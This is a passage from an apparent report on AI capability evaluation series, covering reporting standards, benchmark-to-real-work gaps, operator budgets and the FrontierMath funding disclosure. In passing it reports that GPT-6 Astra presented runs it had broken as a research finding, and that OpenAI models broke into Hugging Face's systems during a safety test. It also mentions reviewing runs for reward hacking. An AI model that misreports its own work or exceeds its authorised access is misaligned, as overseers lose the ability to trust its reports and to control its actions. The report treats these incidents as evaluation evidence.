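| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
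| Every applicable setting that the audit tracked | 1.2% |

Readers usually can't tell whether a paper's tests used reasoning or tools, which makes it especially hard to combine results from different papers into a trend.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts also generalise from one model to AI as a whole, after correcting for mistakes in the AI model's reading, and the practice is becoming more common. A paper with a title such as "AI fails at diagnosis" may be based on tests of a small model with reasoning off and no tools. The audit shows that readers often lack the information they would need to judge whether a stronger model would have passed. It doesn't show whether one would have, because nobody repeated the tests.

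### Proposed reporting rules

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It includes the model's exact identifier, the provider, the test date, reasoning settings, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs. Authors would also have to say whether their claims are about the frontier or only about the kind of model they tested, and whether their conclusions match their evidence.

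Before sending a paper to reviewers, journals could require it to report at least three items: the model identifier, the kind of claim, and whether reasoning was on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that these would add about two sentences to most papers. The separate specification for the checklist sets a different minimum of the identifier and the test date, and they have not yet settled which to use. The date is essential for tracking progress over time because a provider can change the model behind a name. It would therefore be better to require all four items.

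The checklist was designed for single papers, so it has gaps for an evaluation series. None of the 13 item titles mentions the benchmark version, the list of questions or the scoring rule. Costa's proposed standard for forecasts includes the benchmark version, the history of its questions, the method for linking versions, the judge that scored the answers and the settings. Costa also wants forecasters to fix a test of their predictions in advance.

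Government guidance is less specific about trends. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which was open for comment until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. It still seems to be a draft, as NIST's list of updates in early December 2026 showed no final version. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton University, asks NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal, because a model with high average accuracy may still behave inconsistently.

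CAISI, the centre that wrote the draft, appears to have been renamed. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 among the centre's own news. NIST announced a new draft on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in what people can do with a model's help, so this draft concerns studies with human participants rather than benchmarks.

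The July 2026 guidance from NAAIMES, the international network, doesn't cover how to interpret results or build new tests. It refers readers to AI 800-2 and METR's protocol for the special problems of testing agents. An operator can follow the guidance on each test and still plot results from two incompatible versions of it as a single trend line.

Conferences could enforce rules that governments only recommend. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, address one of the largest machine learning conferences. They want authors to list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough, state which version of the model they tested and under what conditions, and give the uncertainty of every number. Each claim would fall into one of three tiers:

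| Tier | What the authors disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and data or a substitute, enough to repeat the test | Full scientific weight |
| Controlled | The same material, but only to confidential reviewers, with a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold |

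The proposal would not cover ordinary benchmark scores unless authors use them to argue that a model is safe or ready for release. It would cover any paper that tests a frontier model's ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, whatever the results. For example, the rules would apply to a paper on AISI's cyber time horizons, but not to one that only reported GPQA Diamond scores.

### Leaks, danger and confidential review

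The main objection to full disclosure is that it would ruin some tests through contamination and make others dangerous. For example, publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help build biological weapons could help someone build one.

This objection is weak against most of the proposed rules. Authors can complete all 13 items of VERSIO-AI without publishing a single question, and knowing that reasoning was turned on doesn't help a developer train on the test. The objection is stronger against the public tier of the NeurIPS proposal, which asks for prompts and data, although it allows authors to provide a substitute for the real data. If authors do publish questions, OpenAI recommends protecting the files with a password and including marker text that lets developers filter them out of training data, but neither measure works if a developer ignores it.

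For dangerous material, Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on confidential review. They compare it to medical ethics boards examining patients' data and security teams studying software flaws before anyone publishes the details. If authors can't show the material even to such reviewers, they can still publish, but they have to weaken the claim. This is a good answer to the argument that secrecy makes checking impossible. It also puts the burden of secrecy on the people making the claim, who would otherwise be asking readers to trust them.

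Confidential reviewers could leak the material or be too close to the companies they check. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge the risk and would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years, limit reviewers' terms to three years, and record who opened which files. These rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. The planned trial would handle at most five papers a year, too few to keep up with frontier model releases.

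Another objection is that strict rules would drive companies to publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing even confidential checks is itself informative. The point about peer review is weaker for evaluation series, because METR, Epoch AI and the government institutes already publish most of their results on their own sites. A conference cannot enforce rules there, so the operators would have to adopt them voluntarily or a funder would have to require them.

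## Checks against real work

A benchmark can have sound questions and honest scores and still say little about ordinary work. People who read a trend chart as evidence about work may be making any of several claims, which a formula helps to keep apart. If a model's time horizon on a test is h, its time horizon on some kind of real work might be

real horizon = k × h^γ

If k and γ are both 1, a model with a measured four-hour horizon completes half of real four-hour tasks. If k is 0.1 and γ is 1, real horizons are a tenth as long but double just as fast. If γ is 0.5, they take twice as long to double. Models rank in the same order on real tasks whenever γ is above zero, as long as individual models stay close to the curve.

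### Trials with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took longer with AI than without it, even though time horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years.

That result describes early-2025 tools. A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

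| Developers | Time with AI, compared with no AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 people from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new people | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, including one who avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

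For example, a developer might have ten tasks of equal length, where AI would save 10% of the time on seven and 80% on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the trial would measure a saving of 10%, although the saving across all ten would be 31%.

Time measurements had also become unreliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Some were less likely to finish tasks they were assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) still concluded that newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but METR describes the data in its update as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

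A survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026 also leaves the size of the effect uncertain. The median reported change in the value of their work was 1.4-fold to 2-fold, but METR gives reasons to doubt the magnitude, and its first trial had already shown that developers can misjudge their own speed-up.

People also change what they work on. A programmer with an agent may build a tool in one hour that would otherwise have taken 20, but if the tool wasn't worth building before, the gain in value is far less than 20-fold. METR therefore distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. Counts of output have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in one of METR's *Notes*, infers from this that individual researchers' uplift is above twofold.

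### The same task with two models

In METR's newest design, all participants use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design in which participants all tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR gave each person eight hours of active human time and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

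Counting only active human time avoids the problem of people doing other work while they wait, and using a fixed task means developers can't choose what to submit. But the 1.8 figure compares two models and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also comes from a single task whose result a computer can measure, which makes it closer to METR's benchmark tasks than to most of a researcher's work.

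The two models came out about four months apart. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would have grown about 2.2-fold between them. Both figures suggest improvement, but they measure different things, because a time horizon describes what an agent finishes alone and the pilot measured people working with an agent.

### Passing a test and being acceptable

Maintainers of software projects routinely decide which changes to accept, so their judgments offer a direct check on the level of a benchmark's scores. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% would have produced an acceptable change for about 40% of the problems. The agents might have done better with more elicitation or with human feedback, as a new employee would.

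In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on a wider range of work, using 11 realistic tasks based on what its own staff do, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

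The same results score 65% or 0% depending on the scoring rule, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first. For example, they suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was testing.

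A later round in November included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led ECI. Hong found that none of the six models met the employee standard. At least at this one employer, leading an index of benchmarks did not mean that a model could do a job unsupervised.

Epoch AI had already removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing solved tasks makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average. Eleven tasks averaging 65% would average about 68% if a twelfth with a perfect score were included. Measuring a trend across rounds would require keeping solved tasks in the calculation.

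### Inside OpenAI and Google

Developers can observe far more real work than outside testers can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how coding agents affect the company's own research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents complete 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

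Results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents also failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A small budget probably doesn't explain the failures, since some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. These are a developer's figures about its own products, though they are not flattering.

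*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the time horizon trend by comparing 80% time horizons on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google with the horizons that the same models' ECI scores would predict on METR's tasks. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a well-known forecast scenario, were 111 and 114 times as long.

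A second comparison uses the frontier on 1 September, for which Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If the first comparison also uses 12 minutes, its predicted horizon is 6.6 hours, and the ratios of 33 and 133 differ only because the two comparisons use different predictions.

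The 6.6-hour figure is plausible. METR measured an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Opus 4.6 in February, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring that to 5.4 hours by October. The same calculation gives only about 4.5 hours for 1 September, so the 26.7-hour figure is well above METR's trend, and the ratios of 133 and 177 deserve little weight.

### Why the horizons differ

The obvious reply to Naam is that the two horizons describe different things. METR removes or repairs broken tasks, whereas real assignments can be vague, and some are impossible, for instance because the idea behind them is wrong. Critics have raised the point about impossible tasks with Naam.

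If 15% of the internal tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope β of 0.6, about the value for Opus 4.6, the impossible tasks cut the 80% time horizon to a tenth of its value, while the 50% time horizon falls by less than half.

OpenAI's researchers also presumably know the code they work on, unlike the people METR times. If a newcomer would need three times as long, a task that takes an insider 12 minutes would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale. Together, these two invented but reasonable corrections would reduce the 33-fold gap to almost nothing.

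The same two corrections work less well at 50% success. A METR-style curve through two points, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about 2 hours 50 minutes (the middle of OpenAI's range on a logarithmic scale), gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 2 hours 10 minutes. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, is nearly 20 times as long. The corrections would still leave about a 3.5-fold gap. This calculation is rough and assumes that OpenAI's two figures describe similar tasks and models. Stricter standards of success could explain some of the rest, as they did when maintainers reviewed SWE-bench solutions.

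The level measured on METR's tasks therefore does not carry over to real work, and the size of the error depends on the success rate and the kind of work. This doesn't make METR's chart wrong about METR's tasks. But vague instructions and missing context affect how much work an agent can take over from a researcher, so a measure that corrects for them would not answer that question. Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable figures. Newsroom America reported that METR's redacted study at Anthropic suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress.

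### Whether real work improves as fast

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. But four months is a short test. At METR's rate, the horizon would have grown about 2.2-fold in that time, and a change in the mix of tasks could easily hide that growth. If employees give a better agent harder work, its success rate will fall, much as METR's developers distorted the second trial by choosing which tasks to submit.

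Agents' scores have risen faster on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The Decoder put the time between the two results at eight months.

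Some of that rise came from elicitation. For the newer models, the testers extended Claude Code and Codex to let agents operate graphical programs, allowed up to 24 hours of computing per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work before a revision. With these changes, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress between models than the rise from 2.5%. To separate the models' contribution to that rise from the effect of elicitation, the testers would need to run a newer model with the original agent.

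AI performance on text-based office tasks seems to be improving more slowly than METR's trend implies. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by MIT researchers that success rates, with minimally sufficient work counted as a success, were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year. Under METR's trend, with a doubling time of 131 days and β = 0.6, a model's odds of success on a given task roughly triple in a year, which raises a 50% success rate to 76%. The MIT estimate covers most AI models, not just the best, so the choice of models may explain part of the difference.

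Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expected progress on the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks to accompany gains in real usefulness, but thought the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could automate whole jobs. Later evidence fits this view. Models are getting better at real work, in some cases very quickly, but no study has followed a fixed sample of ordinary work long enough to show that performance on it improves at the rate METR reports.

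### Whether better models stay better

Benchmark rankings carry over to real work best when the models' scores are far apart. Fable 5, which set an ECI record in June, also beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on freelance projects and Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot. In October, two models at or near the top of ECI tied for first on Epoch AI's staff tasks.

Models released around the same time are harder to rank. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on ECI when Lee compared them, but trailed it on software engineering. Even a new set of similar tasks can change the order. GDPval is a benchmark of knowledge work across 44 occupations, and Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers, scored models on its own extended version as well:

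| Model | Original public benchmark | Mercor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 went from last to first, and the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.2. Four of the models scored within 1.5 points of one another on the public version, so their order there meant little, but Fable 5's move is too large to explain that way. Developers may have tuned the other models more closely to the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may suit Fable 5 better. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

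## Who could run a series and what it costs

An operator can check whether a ranking or trend is reliable by writing new tasks, timing experts on them and retesting old models before developers withdraw them. It has to keep doing this for as long as the series runs. Nonprofits, governments, universities, companies and an industry consortium have all tried some version of this, with very different budgets and reasons to continue.

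### Operators and their budgets

Four of the main operators have public budget figures. METR's are in Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a page of charity data, and Epoch AI (2026) published its own in an annual report. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2025), set out the institute's budget to 2030. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), gives CAISI's figures.

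| Operator | Annual budget | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $8.2 million in 2025, with revenue of $13.6 million | Donations |
| Epoch AI | $5 million spent in 2025, with $10.3 million raised | Donations and commissioned work |
| AISI | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30 | UK science budget |
| CAISI | $11 million, with a request for $28 million in fiscal 2027 | US Congress |

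Each figure covers the whole organisation, so the series alone costs less.

METR set itself the task of finding out whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, helped raise about $38 million for METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million. That would cover roughly two years of spending at the 2025 level. The time horizon series has continued since March 2025, and eleven people contributed to the latest instalment, by Kinniment and colleagues. METR lists 25 technical staff, who also investigate incidents and assess companies' risks.

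Epoch AI had 21 full-time staff in 2025, and it also tracks data centres, chip sales and AI companies. Its benchmarking hub has grown quickly since 2024 because it takes many scores from other testers and mostly needs no special access to models.

A smaller nonprofit can contribute by maintaining one good test. The ARC Prize Foundation maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Epoch AI and CAISI use, and the Center for AI Safety helped create Humanity's Last Exam. Both nonprofits have had to replace questions with harder ones as models improved, so scores on their tests also need linking across versions.

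The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is far larger than any of these, with a budget more than seven times METR's and over 100 technical staff listed. It also has the best access. *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), describes agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. Yet AISI has published only one edition of its trends report, so a large budget and good access don't guarantee a regular public series.

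CAISI has about a seventh of AISI's funding and a mandate broader than measuring trends. The EU AI Act lets the EU AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, and the office buys some of the expertise from outside organizations. METR has a contract to advise the office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists technical consultations for the office in 2026.

Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, shows how a university series can lapse. *HAL* reports that its team has run agents 26,597 times on nine benchmarks and publishes encrypted records of every run. But the team has stopped adding new models, and the newest among the top performers date from 2025. It now studies how reliable agents are, a reasonable choice because universities reward new findings more than repeated tests. Stanford's HELM has continued since 2022, but its several editions use different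 sets of tests, which makes a long trend hard to draw.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep a series running. Artificial Analysis had reached the fifth version of its index by October 2026, when *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) reviewed the benchmarking industry. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, grew out of a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and now has venture capital funding. Vals tests models on legal and financial work. Scale maintains several leaderboards, although Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. Such firms usually test models soon after release, because customers want to know which one to use now and have less reason to pay for a retest of a two-year-old model.

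The industry consortium MLCommons has kept its MLPerf series going since 2018, but the series measures how fast computers train and run AI models, not what the models can do. Hardware makers submit their own results under shared rules and check one another's. They take part because buyers want comparable figures. A consortium of AI developers could run a similar series on model capabilities, though members would probably resist tests on which their models do badly.

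### What a series has to pay for

Running the models is the easiest cost to measure. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the 21,730 runs for HAL's original paper, which tested nine models on nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run on average. Costs vary widely, however. One pass of a frontier model through the GAIA benchmark can cost $2,829, whereas the agent with HAL's best GAIA score cost $178. In another experiment, the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of up to 33 depending on the agent's set-up.

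A more expensive evaluation run doesn't necessarily produce a higher score. On a HAL benchmark of web tasks, GPT-5 scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% for $1,577.

A hypothetical operator that runs a suite of 228 tasks six times, at an average of $20 a run, would make 1,368 runs and pay about $27,000 per model. Longer tasks cost much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, and at that price the same suite would cost about $230,000 per model. The Decoder reported that in a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, each of six models could spend up to $10,000 on the one task. The total of up to $60,000 is more than HAL's 21,730 runs cost.

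Longer tasks need proportionally more expensive human baselines, which are timed attempts by experts that show how long a task takes. In another invented example, three people who each spend 40 hours on a task at $100 an hour cost $12,000. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, so if two more people spend 40 hours each and fail, the same three results cost $20,000. Timing people on 20 such tasks would cost at least $240,000, nearly as much as running nine models through the whole suite at $20 a run.

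The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR pays human testers at least $50 an hour. At that rate, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also expects recruitment to be a problem, because many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month of full-time work.

Operators can avoid some of this by estimating task lengths, but the results are less certain. For the training experiment, METR estimated how much work past improvements had taken by interviewing two experienced contributors and, separately, by asking an AI model. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 of work at $150 an hour. METR still considers the figure very uncertain. The interviews also showed that most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed.

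Writing good tasks takes experts too. For the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI brought leading mathematicians together at a symposium, and a panel tested and approved most of the problems. The tier has 50 problems, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of them. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build, and the best models have mastered it too.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. More runs of existing tasks wouldn't remove that uncertainty. An operator with $12,000 to spend would probably learn more about the best models by adding one new long task than by running half of its existing tasks again.

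Engineering and review take up most of the time in an evaluation. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day in theory, but an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to connect the model and choose a scaffold. During the runs, software breaks and some tasks need repair. Several people then read the runs flagged for possible reward hacking. Without human checks, scores can be inaccurate. On CORE-Bench, a HAL test of whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with automatic marking and 95.5% after people corrected the marks.

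The costs added up below are for a hypothetical series that tests 20 models and adds 20 new tasks in a year. Its ten staff write the tasks, maintain the software and review the transcripts.

| Yearly cost | At $20 a run | At $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Running 20 models | $0.55 million | $4.60 million |
| Human times for 20 tasks of 40 hours | $0.24 million | $0.24 million |
| Ten staff at $200,000 each | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
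| Total | $2.79 million | $6.84 million |

Staff make up 72% of the cheaper budget, which is for short tasks, while model usage makes up 67% of the more expensive one, which is for long tasks. Dropping a few models therefore saves little when tasks are short, but an operator running long tasks may have to choose between covering more models and measuring each one more precisely with more attempts.

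The totals are realistic. In late 2025, METR said each of its three main areas of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The area that includes time horizons also covers other capabilities research.

These estimates leave out bridge runs. Retesting 14 old models on the full suite, the number METR re-estimated for version 1.1, would add $383,000 at $20 a run. Retesting the 31 models that Costa calculated a reliable link needs would add $848,000. An operator that budgets only for new models will be short of money when a change of method requires retesting old ones.

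### What scarce capacity leaves out

According to its log, METR added 20 models, plus several from the Qwen family, in the 14 months to May 2026. If each model takes one to two weeks, a team that did nothing else could have tested between 30 and 60 in that time. METR's staff had other work, and METR says on the page that it may skip releases because of limited capacity. In May the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

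Delays matter as well as omissions. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but METR did not add it to the chart until 4 February 2026. At a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons at the frontier grow by more than a third in two months. Anyone who took the latest point on the chart as the current state of AI would have missed that growth.

The fitted trend is less affected, because METR plots each model at its release date even if it finishes the test much later. Omissions do more damage when they aren't random. METR tends to prioritize models whose results are being used to assess risks from autonomous AI. To run its private tasks on open-weight models, it also has to find a reliable provider that keeps no data. Weaker models that don't raise questions about these risks are therefore more likely to be missing, so readers can't use the chart to measure how far behind less capable developers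 are.

Epoch AI covers new models faster. Hong reported that by November 2026 its index included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, within weeks of their release. Borrowing scores makes this possible but gives Epoch AI less control over test settings. At the start of 2026, it also said it would need larger donations to test frontier open-weight models more consistently.

Early access can make a tester faster, as with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR added to its chart in the month of its release. But in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they now had days with unreleased models where they used to have weeks. To finish in a few days, a tester whose method takes one to two weeks has to cut tasks, attempts or reviews, and the scores then aren't fully comparable with those of models that got the full test.

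Urgent work also competes with the series for staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR's inquiry used $400,000 of tokens, which OpenAI paid for. At $20 a run, the same amount would pay for running the invented suite on more than 14 models. METR can hardly delay such an inquiry until the next chart is ready, and reviewers who are reading transcripts for the inquiry can't work on the series at the same time.

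### How the source of money shapes a series

Grants give an operator the most freedom over its tests, within the limits of what donors care about, but they can leave it dependent on one donor. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave about $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with amounts, and it also supports HAL. If it lost interest in measuring AI progress, both series would be in trouble. METR is less dependent on any one funder, since no single source provides half or more of its revenue.

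*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond individual grants. Many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, belong to a network of organisations that grew with funding from effective altruism. This movement looks for the most effective ways to do good and has put much of its money into preventing AI catastrophes. Shared donors may lead operators to test the same things. METR's focus on autonomous software work fits this concern, since a donor who cared most about schools or hospitals would probably have paid for different tasks.

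Large grants can still provide some stability. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million for general support, enough to cover about four and a half years at its 2025 rate of spending. But Epoch AI's spending rose 70% in 2025. If it kept growing at that pace and the grant covered all of its spending from January 2027, the money would run out in spring 2028.

Public budgets can last longer. AISI has a planned income to 2030, although DSIT calls such figures a guide and can move money between programmes. The plan assumes that AISI will "maintain current operations", and £60 million a year will buy less as prices rise. If longer tests keep getting more expensive, AISI will have to run fewer of them or take money from other work.

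Governments also decide what is worth measuring. The UK renamed AISI in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and Beaumont describes a more focused remit. The US request for CAISI combines several aims, including assessing the state of AI progress, analysing Chinese frontier models and strengthening American dominance over foreign competitors. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are well suited to the second aim, but they compare countries at one date and may not show a trend unless CAISI keeps testing models on the same scale.

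CAISI depends on Congress for its funding each year. The administration asked to raise CAISI's budget by $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The increase may be hard to defend while other NIST programmes are losing staff.

Usage credits from developers cover one of the largest costs of a series, but they last only as long as a developer chooses to give them. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free tokens. HAL acknowledges credits from OpenAI and Google but lists none from Anthropic, whose models account for the most expensive runs among its top performers. Credits can therefore make some developers' models cheaper to evaluate than others'. They also hide the full cost of a series until the operator has to pay it.

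Paid work brings steadier income, but customers choose the questions. Epoch AI completed 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025. OpenAI commissioned the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and xAI and Google DeepMind paid for detailed evaluations of their models' mathematical abilities. This may be one reason the public record includes so many mathematics results. Commissions can also help start a series, as when Google DeepMind commissioned the research behind Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI puts any profit from such work into its public research, including results that no customer would pay for.

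Subscriptions give an operator a reason to keep its tests current by quickly replacing saturated ones. Artificial Analysis's successive index versions are useful to someone choosing a model this month, but each new version interrupts the record of scores over time unless the company retests old models, which few subscribers need. A grant or public contract that paid only for this retesting could make a commercial index a much better historical record at modest cost.

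Developers could also pay into a common fund that chooses the testers, as Tech Policy Press proposed. If ten developers each contributed $500,000, the fund could pay for a $5 million series. But if payment were voluntary and three developers left after a bad result, the series would lose 30% of its income for reporting that result. A compulsory levy would avoid this, but legislators would have to create it, and someone would have to decide which developers owe money and which tests the fund buys.

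### Proposals for a standing public programme

The most concrete proposal is the US administration's request for $28 million for CAISI to lead US testing, including assessing AI progress. The request was still before Congress in June 2026. The increase alone would cover about two and a half times the cost of the invented series, even at the higher price per run. But the published plan doesn't commit CAISI to regular editions, fixed tasks or retests of old models.

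In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A developer's support makes a common fund more plausible. The Accenture arrangement, however, pays for inspections of one company and produces no comparison across developers.

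The AI Evaluator Forum has published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should work, using a model similar to resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. California has taken a different approach with SB 813, a measure to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. Certification might increase the number of qualified testers, but it could also draw them away from public series, which no one is required to fund, because developers would pay for verification.

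METR wants to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry at regular intervals, using capability tests and information from companies. This would require developers' cooperation and continued donations. The main result would be a judgment about risk, and a capability series could supply part of the evidence for it.

None of these proposals includes a legal mandate like the one that has kept the US school assessment NAEP going for more than fifty years. Because Congress requires NAEP, its staff don't have to persuade a donor to pay for another round of the same test. A similar law for AI could leave the testing to a nonprofit or university under a multi-year contract. The UK has already taken a small step in this direction through AISI, which is one of METR's funders.

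## Independence, access and rules of publication

A developer that doesn't fund a tester can still influence the results. It may see the questions in advance, choose which of its models get a public score, or remove evidence from the tester's report.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where earlier models had solved at most 2%. Around the same time, Epoch AI added a note to the paper thanking OpenAI. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI wrote on LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who had contributed problems hadn't known about the funding.

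OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and could see most of the solutions. It promised verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI told some contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but not which one. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

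Such a promise does not rule out other uses. A developer that has the questions can test several versions of a model on them and release the one that scores highest. It can also find the areas of mathematics where its model is weak and buy training data for them.

Epoch AI later withheld the solutions to about 50 problems. In the hardest tier, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems, and only Epoch AI has the other 20. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%), the opposite of what one would expect if access had helped a lot. But the 20 may be easier. Epoch AI could check this by testing models from developers that have seen neither set. If those models scored, say, 45 points higher on the 20 than on the 28, GPT-5.2 Pro's 32-point difference would suggest that access had helped.

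An operator should name its funder to contributors before they start work and to readers in the first version of a paper, and should refuse contracts that forbid this. Epoch AI did better with its capabilities index, which it described in the launch announcement as an independent product that builds on research done with Google DeepMind's support. A funder could still benefit from the choice of benchmarks, for example if the index included more of the image tests on which Gemini models do well. Epoch AI said at the launch that it planned to let users pick their own subset of benchmarks, which would let them check for this.

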